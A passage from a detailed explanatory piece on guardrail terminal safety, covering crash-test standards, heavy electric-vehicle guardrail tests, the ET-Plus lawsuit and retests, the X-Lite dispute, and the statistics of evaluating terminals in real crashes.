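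Test sites also have better ground than many roadsides. Labs install terminals on level ground, normally in compacted, well-drained soil. They don't test in frozen or waterlogged soil unless they are studying its effects. The Transportation Research Board warns that "seemingly insignificant" features such as curbs, slopes and soft soil can make a device fail. A curb might bounce a car's bumper higher than the designer expected, and a post that should snap might lean over in soft soil instead.

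So the tests combine severe impact speeds with favourable site conditions. The Transportation Research Board defends this by saying that standard conditions let engineers compare devices tested in different labs, and that the site matters less for that purpose. The comparison holds on real roads if bad ground affects all devices about equally. But if one terminal needs firm soil for its posts to snap and another doesn't, the one that did better in the lab could do worse on a roadside with soft soil.

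Report 350 also has no tests for motorcycles or bicycles, and it doesn't evaluate whether a device will still work after years of freezing, thawing and moisture. Designers often modify a device during or after the tests, to improve it or make it cheaper. The report's general rule is to repeat a test if there is reasonable uncertainty about the effect of the change, but someone has to decide what counts as reasonable, and the designer may be confident that a small change is harmless.

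The Transportation Research Board expects some devices that meet every crash-test criterion to have untested "windows of vulnerability" in service. It also expects some devices that fail a criterion to be worth their cost in certain places. It calls crash testing necessary but not sufficient, and says that studying a device on real roads is perhaps more important.

The warning is candid, but it isn't much help to someone choosing a terminal because it doesn't specify which devices have such windows or how often drivers will encounter them. The manual says only that the tests are meant to represent a large majority of collisions.

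### How a changing fleet ages a test

Even a perfect test matrix would go out of date, because the 95th-percentile vehicle of one decade may be ordinary in the next. Report 350 replaced a 4,500-pound sedan with a pickup because light trucks had become almost a quarter of the passenger vehicles on American roads. MASH then made both main test vehicles heavier. Electric vehicles now raise the same problem because their batteries make them heavy.

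For hits on the face of a guardrail, engineers measure how hard a vehicle loads the rail by its impact severity:

Impact severity = ½ × mass × (speed × sine of the angle)²

Multiplying the speed by the sine of the angle gives the part of the vehicle's motion that points directly into the rail. Impact severity is the kinetic energy of that part. At 100 km/h and 25 degrees, it works out as follows:

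| Vehicle | Mass | Impact severity |
|---|---|---|
| MASH small car | 1,100 kg | 76 kJ |
| Tesla Model 3 sedan | 1,770 kg | 122 kJ |
| MASH pickup | 2,270 kg | 156 kJ |
| 7,000-pound electric pickup | 3,175 kg | 219 kJ |

The electric pickup's impact severity is 40 percent higher than that of the MASH pickup, the heaviest passenger vehicle in the MASH tests. The MASH pickup would reach the same figure if it hit the rail at 30 degrees instead of 25, or at 118 km/h instead of 100. A heavier vehicle can therefore use up the margin a barrier has for crashes at higher speeds or steeper angles. *Designing Roadside Safety Hardware for Emerging Vehicle Types*, from the Transportation Pooled Fund, a research program run by several states, warns that designers have optimized many devices for the current MASH conditions, leaving little or no factor of safety.

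In October 2023, engineers at the University of Nebraska's crash-test facility drove a Rivian R1T, an electric pickup weighing more than 7,000 pounds, into a standard steel guardrail at 60 mph. The pickup tore through and lost little speed, according to the University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Nebraska experts weigh highway safety and electric vehicles* (2024). The facility had developed this guardrail partly to prevent the ruptures and rollovers that occurred with older systems, and had tested it with 5,000-pound pickups.

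In September 2023, a month before the Rivian test, the Nebraska engineers tested the same type of guardrail with a Tesla Model 3. The car lifted the rail, passed under it and came to rest behind it. Weight could explain the Rivian result, but it can't explain this one. At about 3,900 pounds, the Tesla weighs less than the test pickup and more than the small test car, and the guardrail had passed with both.

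*Revolution Requires Evolution* (Bligh, 2025) describes a follow-up test in Texas, carried out by the institute where Bligh runs the roadside safety program. In June 2024, engineers there crashed a Tesla Model 3 into a thrie-beam guardrail at 62 mph and 25 degrees. This guardrail has a deeper and stronger rail that leaves 5 inches less space underneath, and the engineers hoped it would keep the car from sliding under. The car wedged beneath the rail, which then ruptured and let the car through. Bligh had never seen a thrie-beam rupture in a career of nearly 40 years, even though engineers had tested the design with a truck and a bus.

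Bligh suggests several reasons. The battery gives the car a low center of gravity, and the low, sloping nose can slip under a rail. The car also has no engine behind the nose to resist the rail, so the rail can cut further into the front of the car, which may help to tear it.

These explanations are plausible, but the tests don't show how much each one contributes. Some of the features, such as a low nose, are also found in gasoline cars. Testing a gasoline sedan of the same weight and shape would help show how much of the problem comes from the missing engine and the position of the battery. With only one Tesla test on each type of guardrail, it isn't clear how often either would fail.

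Still, a single failure refutes the assumption that a barrier can handle every vehicle between the two test weights. Bligh calls this assumption "interpolative", because engineers infer the result for the middle of the range from tests at its ends. The Tesla was within the tested range for weight, speed and angle, but it was unusual in ways that the matrix doesn't measure, and it got past two barriers that had passed their crash tests.

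The Nebraska facility ran its fourth electric-vehicle test on July 1, 2024, with another Rivian R1T. All four tests raised concerns about current barriers, according to the University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Nebraska tests suggest U.S. highways not ready for widespread EV use* (2024). The tests that Nebraska and Texas have described in detail were all on the face of a guardrail, so they don't show how a terminal would perform. In a head-on crash, a terminal has to deal with all of the vehicle's kinetic energy. For a 3,175 kg pickup at 100 km/h, that is about 1,225 kilojoules, 40 percent more than for the MASH pickup.

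By April 2026, ten states had committed about $1.5 million over three years to the Transportation Pooled Fund program. Its first priority is to improve hardware that fails when hit by heavier and electric vehicles. A separate national project, NCHRP 22-61, tests other standard designs to find out which of them also fail with these vehicles.

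## What went wrong with terminals that had passed?

Public arguments about deaths at crash-tested terminals tend to mix four explanations. The manufacturer might have changed the design without disclosing it. The crash might have been outside the tested range, for example because the car was going too fast. A crew might have installed the terminal badly or built it with mismatched parts. Or the design might be defective, so the terminal fails even in crashes it should handle.

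Evidence for one of these often isn't evidence for another. A manufacturer can hide a harmless change or fully disclose a defective design. In the long dispute over the ET-Plus, a jury, a test laboratory, a panel of highway engineers and an appeals court mostly answered different questions, so their conclusions contradict each other less than they seem to.

### From five inches to four

Trinity Industries makes the ET-Plus under an exclusive license from Texas A&M University, whose engineers designed it. FHWA accepted the terminal in January 2000 after one new crash test, in which a pickup hit it head-on. FHWA relied on earlier tests of the ET-2000 for the other crashes in the test matrix, because the two terminals' heads had the same throat.

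The guide channels, which keep the head lined up with the rail, were 5 inches wide. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute says its engineers noticed that they were wider than necessary. The engineers recommended narrowing the channels to 4 inches to keep the head straighter.

Cost was also a factor, according to *Joshua Harman v. Trinity Industries, Inc., et al* (Higginbotham, 2017), the federal appeals court opinion that decided the case. In a 2004 email, a Trinity vice president estimated that the change would save $2 a terminal, or $50,000 a year. The vice president also wrote, "I'm feeling that we could make this change with no announcement." Higginbotham thought this was weak evidence of fraud, since $50,000 was less than a tenth of one percent of Trinity's gross profit, and people at Trinity had also predicted in emails that the terminal would be better. The point about the money is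 fair, but a small saving doesn't explain why anyone would want to avoid an announcement.

In May 2005, the Texas A&M engineers used a head with 4-inch channels in a test they had already planned, in which a small car hit a terminal on a taller, 31-inch guardrail. The terminal passed. The report to FHWA described the new rail height but not the new channels, and FHWA accepted the system that September. Trinity maintains that it sent the engineers a drawing of the new head and that they mistakenly left the drawing out of the report.

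The institute describes two more tests of the 4-inch head in 2010. It passed both, one at a higher speed than the usual test and the other at 44 mph. Like the 2005 test, both used the small car, hitting slightly off-center. One of the engineers testified that the pickup test didn't need repeating because the changes to the head couldn't have altered the result. He may well have been right, but this was a prediction. In its history of the terminal, the institute mentions no test of the 4-inch head with a pickup, or at an angle, in the head's first seven years on sale.

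### The theory that the rail jams

FHWA learned of the change from Joshua Harman, a competitor and former customer of Trinity who had made his own terminal heads through a company called SPIG Industries. He drove around the country looking for guardrail crashes, collected six to eight ET-Plus heads, and found several differences from the older design. In January 2012 he took his measurements and photographs to FHWA.

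Trinity met FHWA the next month and said it had inadvertently left the change out of the 2005 report. An FHWA engineer later watched the video of the 2005 test and concluded that the head had the narrower channels.

Harman's claim was that the new head jams. SPIG Industries' *Failure Assessment Of Guardrail Extruder Terminals* (2012) calls this "throat lock" and explains it roughly as follows:

1. As the head squeezes the W-shaped rail flat, the rail spreads up and down and gets taller.
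2. The rail leaves the throat through a narrow exit gap. A smaller gap makes the rail spread more while it is still inside. SPIG measured gaps of 1.1 to 1.6 inches on older heads and 1.0 to 1.2 inches on newer ones.
3. On the newer heads, the ends of the guide channels stick three-quarters of an inch into the throat. This cuts the height available there from 15.675 inches to 14.475.
4. With a 1.2-inch exit gap, the spreading rail is too tall for this space by 0.75 to 1.25 inches. It catches on the ends of the channels, crumples and locks.

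Once the head stops sliding, the car pushes against stiff steel, which can fold and pierce the car. In this theory, the reduced height and smaller exit gap are the main causes of the problem, although the public dispute was mostly about the width of the channels.

The geometric explanation is plausible, but SPIG's evidence came from wrecked heads, not crash tests. A crumpled rail could be the cause of the failure or a result of it, because a head that twists out of line would probably crumple the rail too. SPIG concluded that the rail will jam in any newer head with a gap under 1.3 inches, but its presentation included newer heads in which the rail had bent over at one edge and fed through for some distance.

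Harman also had a lot to gain. A prospectus for potential investors in SPIG described a recall of Trinity's terminals as a billion-dollar opportunity. Higginbotham notes that the terminal Harman hoped to sell shared at least three of the features Harman had called defects. These are reasons to want evidence from someone else, but they don't make his theory false, and without him FHWA might never have learned of the change.

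### The suspensions and the verdict

In March 2012 Harman sued Trinity under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and share the proceeds. The suit alleged that Trinity had falsely certified that the modified terminals met Report 350, leading states to claim federal money for them. The government declined to join. In June 2014, shortly before the first trial, FHWA announced that the 4-inch ET-Plus had been continuously eligible for federal money since September 2005.

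That trial ended in a mistrial, and some states acted before the second one. In an October 10 memo to FHWA's field offices, *E-Plus W-Beam Guardrail Terminal*, Furst (2014) reported that Missouri and Massachusetts had suspended the ET-Plus from their approved lists. Furst described the suspensions as local decisions and asked every state for information about crashes. In *ET-Plus System Guardrail End Treatment*, Massachusetts chief engineer Leavenworth cited concerns about performance, including those in a University of Alabama at Birmingham study of terminals in real crashes.

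Later in October, the jury found that Trinity had defrauded the government and set the damages at $175 million. The law triples damages, which brought them to $525 million, and the judge added a penalty of $8,250 for each of 16,771 false claims. The total was about $663 million, before legal fees.

The award came from an estimate that assumed the terminals were worth only scrap, so its size doesn't show that the jury found them worthless. Harman's damages expert estimated that the government had reimbursed states $218 million for ET-Plus terminals, then subtracted $43 million for their value as scrap metal. He used scrap value because Harman's lawyers said the evidence would show that the terminals had no value, and he gave no opinion of his own about what they were worth.

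More states then stopped using the terminal. Hallenbeck (2014), in *Suspension of the ET-Plus, ET-Plus 31, ET-2000 Plus, and ET-2000*, announced that California had suspended the whole family of terminals from November 10, including the ET-2000, which never had the disputed change. Trinity stopped selling the ET-Plus while it waited for new crash tests.

### Eight more crashes

FHWA had asked Trinity to arrange these tests at an independent laboratory. According to FHWA's *Retesting of the ET-Plus*, the heads came from the California transportation department's stock to ensure they were the same as those on the road. Between December 10, 2014, and January 27, 2015, the Southwest Research Institute ran Report 350's four end-on tests twice, first with the rail 27¾ inches high and then at 31 inches. The laboratory, FHWA, and Clay Gabler, a Virginia Tech biomedical engineer under contract to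 FHWA, each judged that the ET-Plus had passed all eight tests.

The results would mean little if Trinity had sold several versions of the head. Durkos (2014), an employee of a competitor, alleged in an email to FHWA, *Field Guide for Identification of In Service End Terminals*, that Trinity had changed the dimensions again in 2013. FHWA engineers therefore measured 1,048 installed heads in five states with a tape measure and a carpenter's rule, as AASHTO & FHWA Task Force's *ET-Plus 4” Device Dimensions* describes. The U.S. Department of Transportation reported that the measurements showed no evidence of multiple versions and that the tested heads were representative of those on the road.

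FHWA's *Full Scale Crash Testing of the ET-Plus Guardrail Terminal* (2015) reports no damage to the passenger compartment in any of the four tests at the lower height. Gabler (2015), in *Inspection and Assessment of Crash Test Protocols*, gives these results for the 31-inch rail:

| Test | Vehicle and angle | Speed | Occupant impact velocity (preferred limit 9 m/s) | Ridedown acceleration (preferred limit 15 g) | Door or compartment pushed in |
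|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Small car, 0°, off-center | 102.8 km/h | 8.2 m/s | 11.8 g | 6.75 inches |
| 31 | Pickup, 0° | 103.8 km/h | 5.9 m/s | 8.0 g | None |
| 32 | Small car, 15° | 98.5 km/h | 7.9 m/s | 6.4 g | None |
| 33 | Pickup, 15° | 93.0 km/h | 4.7 m/s | 9.0 g | None |

The pickup in test 33 was 3 km/h slower than the tolerance allows. Gabler argued that this didn't matter, because the terminal gated properly and the readings were far below the limits. That seems reasonable. The dispute was about test 30, the last of the eight.

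In that test, a Geo Metro hit the terminal with the head to the right of the car's center. The rail folded toward the traffic side while the car spun clockwise, and the fold hit the driver's door at about 41 km/h, pushing it in as far as the steering wheel. After the crash, the laboratory measured 6.75 inches of deformation.

Report 350 doesn't permit deformation that "could cause serious injuries" but doesn't define a serious injury. The dummy in the driver's seat carried no instruments, so the reviewers had to estimate what would have happened to a person.

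FHWA's *Full Scale Crash Testing of the ET-Plus 31-inch Guardrail Terminal* (2015) relies on a National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) search of 17 years of crash data. NHTSA estimated that the driver's risk of a serious lower-leg injury was 0.3 percent in crashes with similar damage to the same part of the door.

Gabler looked for a similar test with an instrumented dummy. He found one from 2000 in which a wide moving barrier hit the side of a Geo Metro at 50 km/h and crushed the outside of the door by 7.6 inches. The sideways force on the dummy's thigh was 1.7 kilonewtons, below the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's 2.8-kilonewton limit for a good rating. He concluded that a driver in test 30 would probably not have been at risk of serious injury. But he acknowledged that the barrier spread its force along the side of the car, while the folded rail hit a narrow part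 of the door.

The Safety Record Blog (2015), a critic of FHWA, called the result an obvious failure. It objected, among other things, that 6.75 inches understates how far the door was pushed in, because a door springs partly back after a crash. This is true and matters for what the driver would have felt, but it matters less for NHTSA's comparison, because investigators of real crashes also measure the cars afterwards.

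A better objection is that the comparison included the wrong crashes. The blog points out that NHTSA's sample mixed in rollovers and collisions between vehicles, whereas hitting a narrow object concentrates the force and is more likely to injure someone. It cites a 2013 paper that Gabler himself co-wrote about cars sliding sideways into guardrails. Terminals accounted for about 25 percent of those crashes but almost 70 percent of the driver injuries.

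The blog also objected that FHWA had estimated injuries only below the knee, although the door hit the dummy's thigh. On the injury scale that FHWA and Gabler used, a broken thighbone counts as serious, but a broken shin is moderate at worst. If the blog read FHWA's estimate correctly, the result was almost certain to be low. When Nadeau and Furst (2015) presented the analysis to reporters in *Guardrails Media Call*, they mentioned the lower leg but then gave 0.3 percent as the risk of serious injury from the damaged door.

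Claims Journal (2015) reports that Kane of the Safety Institute, a safety advocacy group, also complained that FHWA had ignored possible injuries to the left arm and torso. Trinity's spokesman replied, "He's just wrong. The ET-Plus passed the test." FHWA replied in a statement to the construction magazine ENR that the laboratory, the outside expert and the two federal agencies had all reached the same conclusion independently.

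They wrote separate assessments, but all of them used the laboratory's measurement of the door, and none had readings from the dummy, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. Also, the question in Report 350 is whether the damage *could* cause serious injury, and Gabler answered that it was *unlikely* to, which doesn't rule it out. Almost any crash would fail if "could" were read literally, so some judgment was unavoidable. Repeating the test with an instrumented dummy would have settled much of the argument.

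The retests are better evidence against the claim that the newer head always jams. If the tested heads had exit gaps like those SPIG measured, at least the seven undisputed tests contradict its prediction. They can't rule out an occasional jam, because a head that jams in one crash out of ten would still have a 48 percent chance of getting through seven crashes without jamming.

The tests also don't show whether the design change made the terminal worse. To find out, the laboratory would have had to crash cars into the old 5-inch heads under the same conditions. If the 5-inch head had also folded the rail into the door in test 30, that would suggest the narrower channels were not the cause.

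### What happened in crashes on the road

In 2015, FHWA and AASHTO formed a second joint task force to look at real crashes. Its members and FHWA's staff gathered 1,231 cases from states, federal databases, news reports, safety groups and Harman's lawyers. FHWA screened them and sent 161 on for detailed review.

The sample was deliberately skewed. FHWA increasingly picked cases in which someone had died or the rail had entered the car, and dropped many in which the terminal seemed to work. Of the 161 terminals, 71 were ET-Pluses with 4-inch channels, only 8 were ET-Pluses with 5-inch channels, and 52 were ET-Pluses with channels of unknown width. The FHWA report on the review therefore warns that the cases can't show how often terminals fail or which model is safest.

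The task force identified three kinds of impact that caused problems. In each, the rail can bend sharply, or kink. The head can then no longer slide along the rail and absorb energy, and the folded steel can pierce a vehicle.

In a side impact, the car is usually sliding or spinning when its side hits the head. The spin knocks the head out of line with the rail early in the crash, and the rail kinks. The kink then hits a door instead of the engine and bumper. In one case, another vehicle hit a 1987 Ford Bronco on an interstate and sent it skidding into a 4-inch ET-Plus. The head flattened only about two feet of rail before the rail kinked. The kink crushed the driver's door and started the car rolling. The rollover threw out both occupants, who were not wearing seat belts, and the driver died.

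A corner impact starts more gently, often with a sleeping driver who drifts off the road. The head meets the car near a headlight, and the crash can then unfold like this:

1. The car's momentum acts through its center of gravity, but the rail pushes back at the corner. Because the two forces aren't in line, the car starts to turn.
2. The turning car bends the head sideways, and the rail kinks where it enters the head.
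3. The head folds across the front of the car and stops absorbing energy.
4. The car keeps moving. The rail further along buckles and forms a second kink.
5. By now the car has turned enough to expose its side, and one of the kinks can go through the door or the footwell.

This happened to the driver of a 2005 Chevrolet Impala who fell asleep with the cruise control on. The head flattened about 15 feet of rail before the first kink formed, and a second kink came through near the driver's feet, causing a serious injury. For the same force, a hit at the edge of the car has twice the turning effect of the off-center hit in test 30.

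In a high-energy impact, the vehicle is heavier or faster than those in the tests. It stays in contact with the terminal's head for longer, so small problems have more time to build up. The driver might steer or brake, the vehicle might ride over a fallen post, or a joint in the rail might catch as it passes through the head. The head can correct a small misalignment, but if the misalignment grows too large, the rail bends.

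One such case involved a delivery-type truck weighing between 10,000 and 14,000 pounds, on a road with a 45 mph limit. At that speed, the truck would have had between 918 and 1,285 kilojoules of kinetic energy, compared with 772 for the Report 350 pickup. The rail went through the passenger compartment and into the cargo box, and the crash was fatal. In another fatal case, a Jeep left a road with an 80 mph limit. A car traveling at that limit has about 66 percent more kinetic energy than the same car at the test speed.

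A terminal can also work properly at first and then leave the car exposed to another hazard. New Hampshire officials believed that an ET-Plus on Interstate 93 had coiled the rail as designed. The vehicle then reached the stiffer guardrail beyond the terminal, and that guardrail kinked. News reports said the rail entered the vehicle and seriously injured two people.

The task force found no evidence that these limits were unique to the 4-inch ET-Plus. Of the 15 crashes it chose to illustrate them, seven involved that model and seven involved others, including the old 5-inch ET-Plus and two designs from a different family. The channel width in the remaining crash was unknown. These crashes are good evidence that other terminals can fail in the same ways, but the sample was too skewed to show whether they fail equally often, which a state choosing between them would want to know.

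The review also found little evidence of jamming. The task force thought the rail had met high resistance inside the head in only one of the 161 cases, and it suspected that a damaged piece of rail was the cause. FHWA had selected some of these cases from a list of 231 that Harman's lawyers described as failures of the 4-inch head. If the ET-Plus usually failed by jamming, one would expect more such cases. But the task force worked mostly from photographs and had no certified crash reconstructionists, so it could have missed some jams.

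The task force decided against recommending more Report 350 tests because the three kinds of impact were outside that test matrix. Passing more of those tests would not have shown what happens when a terminal's head hits a car door, which is an argument for different tests. Months earlier, Safety Research & Strategies (2015), a safety consultancy, had complained that FHWA's retests left out the off-center crashes that were causing problems on the road. The task force called for research on corner and side impacts and asked states to move to MASH for new terminals.

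### What the appeals court decided

In September 2017, the federal appeals court threw out the verdict against Trinity. It ruled that Harman hadn't proved Trinity's alleged false statements were "material", meaning capable of influencing the government's decision to pay.

By June 2014, FHWA knew about the narrower channels and the other changes, largely because Harman had explained them, but it kept paying for the terminals. Higginbotham called this very strong evidence that the omission didn't matter to the government, and found nothing in the record to outweigh it.

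Harman had argued that FHWA was still missing important information, including five failed crash tests. Those tests used an experimental version that angled away from the road and that Trinity never sold. Bligh, a Texas A&M engineer, testified that the angle made it a very different system. The court agreed and treated the failures as irrelevant. The tests did use the ET-Plus head, so they might interest an engineer studying its limits, but they weren't failures of the terminal installed on roads.

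The court didn't decide whether Trinity's certifications were false, or whether Trinity knew they were. Trinity's president had conceded at trial that the company should have presented the change to FHWA and "mistakenly" hadn't. But Report 350 lets engineers use their judgment about whether a change needs a new test, and Higginbotham saw a substantial argument that Trinity had to disclose only significant changes.

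Neither the verdict nor its reversal settled whether the ET-Plus is safe. Higginbotham called the 2015 retests compelling and wrote that they rebutted much of Harman's case, but the ruling didn't depend on them. The court held that the choice to keep the terminal on the road belonged to the government, not a jury.

According to ENR, FHWA had already begun requiring crash tests of modified devices in May 2015, even if it had accepted the originals under older guidelines. Under that rule, a manufacturer making the same change to the ET-Plus would have had to test the modified device and submit the results.

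### The X-Lite and the speed of real traffic

The X-Lite, the telescoping terminal made by Lindsay, led to a similar dispute, but without the hidden change. FHWA accepted it based on crash tests at the standard speed of about 62 mph. Tennessee's transportation department stopped approving it because of concerns about how it performed in faster crashes. In 2017, FHWA reviewed the original tests and found no notable fault in them, but Tennessee and other states removed X-Lites from their roads anyway. Lindsay argued that the terminal had met the federal criteria and that no terminal can protect people in every crash.

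All of this can be true at once because FHWA was checking whether the X-Lite had properly passed its test at 62 mph, while Tennessee had to decide whether to leave it beside roads where people drive faster. Reviewing that test can't show what happens at 70 mph, when the same car has about 27 percent more kinetic energy. Tennessee could choose another terminal without proving that the X-Lite was defective.

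The X-Lite also shows how hard it can be to tell whether a terminal failed because its design was defective or because the crash was outside the tested range. It would be unreasonable to blame a terminal for failing to stop a loaded truck at 90 mph, but 70 mph is an ordinary speed on an American interstate. If one terminal fails at 70 mph and another of similar cost doesn't, it seems fair to call the first a poor design for that road, even if both passed at 62. To find out, researchers would need to test several terminals at the higher speed or make a good comparison of their crash records.

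### Terminals that nobody tested

Some of the terminals in the 2015 review differed from the tested design because of how crews had built or placed them. The task force found these faults, among others:

- A bolted cable bracket in place of the correct tabbed one, which may keep the terminal from absorbing energy as designed.
- Foundation tubes sticking more than 4 inches out of the ground, where they can snag the underside of a car and stop it abruptly.
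- Terminals designed for a straight rail on a rail that angles away from the road, and the reverse.
- Terminals on curves, although the head needs a straight run of rail to slide along.
- Terminals behind curbs or on uneven ground, which can make a car unstable before it hits.

In a few places, the land behind the rail was flat and clear, so the guardrail may not have been needed at all.

A terminal that passed testing can also become an untested device when installers add another manufacturer's parts. According to Higginbotham, installers put unapproved SPIG heads on guardrails across Virginia, with falsified documents. The trial judge excluded this evidence as an improper attack on Harman's character. The evidence still matters for interpreting crashes, because neither company tested a terminal that combines one company's head with the other's system.

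The task force couldn't tell how much any installation fault had contributed to an injury. Photographs from before a crash were rare, and rescue crews often cut or moved the rail before anyone took a picture. So a manufacturer can blame the installer, and an injured driver can blame the design, with little evidence to decide between them.

A single death can also have several causes. If a terminal has the wrong bracket and a car going 75 mph hits it near the car's corner, the crash is outside the tested range and the installation is faulty. The right bracket might or might not have saved the driver.

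The Report 350 tests start with an intact terminal, but even a correctly installed terminal can be damaged in a crash and left unrepaired. Massachusetts sent FHWA a report about an ET-Plus that was still damaged from an earlier crash when a second, fatal crash happened there.

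## Why is evidence from real crashes so hard to get?

The disputes over the ET-Plus and the X-Lite dragged on partly because nobody knew how often each terminal killed or seriously injured people compared with its rivals. To find out, engineers need an in-service performance evaluation, a systematic study of how installed devices perform in real crashes. American crash-test guidelines have recommended these evaluations since 1981, but highway agencies have done few, according to FHWA (2021). In 2005, an FHWA official called the monitoring of roadside safety features "minimal at best".

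Even a small evaluation can find a problem that the crash tests missed. Wisconsin installed 43 ET-2000 terminals along an interstate in Milwaukee County and followed them for five years. Inspections after crashes showed that reflectors on the terminals sometimes kept the rail from separating from its posts, so the state removed the reflectors. But the trial recorded only 20 crashes. According to the National Academies' *Methods of Measuring Performance*, a failure that happens in one crash out of 30 has less than a 50 percent chance of appearing in 20 crashes.

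### What an evaluation needs

To compare two types of terminal fairly, researchers need an inventory of the terminals on the road, records of crashes of every severity, and the type and prior condition of the terminal in each crash. They also need a measure of exposure, meaning how often vehicles pass or hit each type.

Only a few states keep an inventory of the types and locations of their roadside devices. For an evaluation in Washington State, researchers first had to survey 752 miles of road, where they recorded 2,318 terminals. When California joined the federal pilot, a spot check in its chosen district showed that the models under study made up only about 30 percent of the end hardware, so the state had to add roads from a second district to find enough crashes to study.

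Crash records leave out most minor crashes. Iowa estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its guardrail crashes go unreported, but that may be low for terminals. Researchers monitored the terminals on a 22-mile stretch of interstate there for a year and saw evidence of 69 collisions, only four of which drivers or witnesses had reported to the police. Most of the 69 caused very minor damage or none, so the share of crashes that go unreported may depend on whether a scrape counts as a crash.

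Unrecorded crashes matter because researchers often judge a terminal by the share of its crashes that are severe. Suppose drivers hit one terminal used in towns and another used on country roads 1,000 times each, and 20 of the crashes at each are severe. Police record all the severe crashes, but they record only 700 crashes in total at the town terminal and 400 at the country one. The severe share then appears to be 2.9 percent for the town terminal and 5 percent for the country one, although it is really 2 percent for both.

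Crash databases also contain little information about which model of terminal a car hit. In Wisconsin, Chitturi and colleagues couldn't identify the type of terminal in every crash. Sicking, one of the engineers who wrote Report 350, told the National Academies that in one state, a quarter of the crashes coded as involving a terminal hadn't involved one, and that another state had coded 20 percent of its guardrail crashes as crashes into bridge rails. Random mix-ups between two models make them look more alike than they are, which tends to hide a bad terminal.

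A crash can also destroy evidence of the terminal's condition before impact. Investigators can often work this out from the wreckage, but they have to get there before the repair crew and know what to look for. In the federal pilot, data collectors identified each terminal by its head alone and didn't check whether it had the right parts.

Exposure is perhaps the hardest to measure. In one Connecticut district in the mid-1990s, 1 percent of police-reported barrier crashes on interstates killed or incapacitated someone, compared with 5 percent on other roads. A barrier that the state used mostly away from interstates could look dangerous just because of its location. In Washington, drivers hit one design, the slotted rail terminal, four times as often as the old BCT for the same amount of passing traffic. The researchers didn't explain the difference. Ramps might be part of the reason, since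 they had 3 percent of the terminals but 16 of the 30 crashes.

### The Alabama study

In 2014, Schrum, a researcher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, found a way to compare terminals without records of minor crashes. The Safety Institute sponsored the work. According to Safety Research & Strategies (2014), the first version of the study used eight years of crashes in Missouri and Ohio. The estimated risk of a severe injury was 1.36 times as high with the ET-Plus as with the ET-2000, and the estimated risk of a death was 2.86 times as high.

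The version from that October used a case-control design, which compares the terminals in severe crashes (the cases) with other terminals nearby (the controls). In Missouri, the cases came from single-vehicle crashes between 2005 and 2014 that killed or incapacitated someone. They included 93 ET-Pluses and 49 older terminals of the ET-2000 type. The controls were all the terminals in the 10 miles of road leading up to each crash site, and they included 1,200 ET-Pluses and 961 of the older type.

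If the two types were equally safe and cars hit them equally often, the 142 severe crashes should be split in the same proportion as the controls. That would put about 79 at ET-Pluses and 63 at the older terminals, instead of 93 and 49. The study expressed the difference as an odds ratio:

(93 ÷ 49) ÷ (1,200 ÷ 961) = 1.52

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.06 to 2.17, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Ratios for deaths are much less certain because deaths are rarer. With the same controls, 17 fatal crashes at ET-Pluses and 4 at ET-2000s would give a ratio of 3.40, with an interval from about 1.1 to 10. If two of the 17 terminals were actually ET-2000s, the ratio would drop to 2.0.

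The calculation depends on the assumption that cars hit both types equally often. If they hit each ET-Plus 52 percent more often, the study would produce the same 1.52 even if both types were equally safe. The fourfold gap in Washington suggests that a difference of this size is quite possible. The National Academies describe one way it could happen. If Missouri replaced crashed ET-2000s with ET-Pluses, the newer terminals would have accumulated where cars tend to run off the road.

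The bias could also make the ET-Plus look safer than it was. If crews installed many of the 1,200 ET-Pluses partway through the ten years, those terminals had less time to be in a crash.

FHWA commissioned a peer review of the study in December 2014. According to FHWA (2015), all four reviewers doubted some of its assumptions and worried that its selection of crashes might be biased. They also questioned the decision to look only at fatal and severe crashes. All four considered the findings questionable or invalid.

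The objection to using only severe crashes seems weaker than the others. Case-control studies of crash severity normally start from severe cases, and including minor crashes would have introduced the reporting problems that the design avoids. But the doubts about exposure are serious. A ratio of 1.52 was a good reason to investigate the ET-Plus further, but not enough to show that it was more dangerous. The ratio also compares the ET-Plus with the ET-2000, so it doesn't show whether the narrower guide channels made any difference.

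### How many crashes are enough?

Even with perfect records, severe crashes are rare enough that a comparison needs a lot of data. Suppose 2.3 percent of crashes into one terminal are severe, North Carolina's rate for guardrail ends, and another terminal has twice that rate, 4.6 percent. A standard formula gives the number of crashes researchers need for each terminal:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

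Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.023 and 0.046. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent when the terminals are equally safe, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The formula gives about 980 crashes per terminal. Researchers would expect about 23 of those to be severe at the safer terminal and 45 at the other.

With only 100 crashes per terminal, researchers would expect two or three severe crashes with one terminal and four or five with the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Comparing deaths alone would require even more data, about 3,900 crashes per terminal to detect a doubling of North Carolina's 0.6 percent fatality rate.

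Bigger differences are easier to find. Detecting a fivefold difference, from 2.3 to 11.5 percent, takes only about 115 crashes per group. In a 2014 study summarized by the National Academies, Johnson and Gabler used federal investigations of frontal crashes involving 711 vehicles. They found that the odds of serious injury were 4.2 to 5.3 times higher at terminals that didn't comply with Report 350 than at terminals that did. They don't appear to have accounted for differences between roads, which might explain some of the gap. Still, this is fairly good evidence that the crash tests screen out some bad designs, though it doesn't help a state choose between two terminals that both passed.

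### The federal pilot

FHWA and NHTSA began their first joint study of barrier crashes in 1982 and suspended it in 1986, partly because the sample was too small. They tried again in 2015, with the transportation departments of California, Massachusetts, Missouri and Pennsylvania, and the Pennsylvania Turnpike Commission.

In *Emerging Data Collection Partnerships* (2017), Evans and Eigen described the plan to evaluate each terminal's risk to vehicle occupants and its sensitivity to site conditions and poor installation. But they warned that two years might not produce enough crashes for statistically significant conclusions. The final report narrowed the aim to finding out whether highway agencies could collect this kind of data with their own staff, and stated that the pilot was not meant to determine which terminals performed better.

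The pilot had counted 204 crashes by the end of March 2017. When it ended in January 2019, it had 567, of which 61 didn't meet its criteria. "Serious" in this table means that an ambulance took someone from the scene:

| Terminal | Crashes by March 2017 | Of these, serious or fatal | Crashes in final count | Of these, serious or fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Kinking Terminal | 39 | 9 | 134 | 18 |
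| ET-Plus, 4-inch | 71 | 11 | 131 | 24 |
| X-Lite | 34 | 5 | 109 | 21 |
| ET-Plus, 5-inch | 14 | 0 | 29 | 2 |
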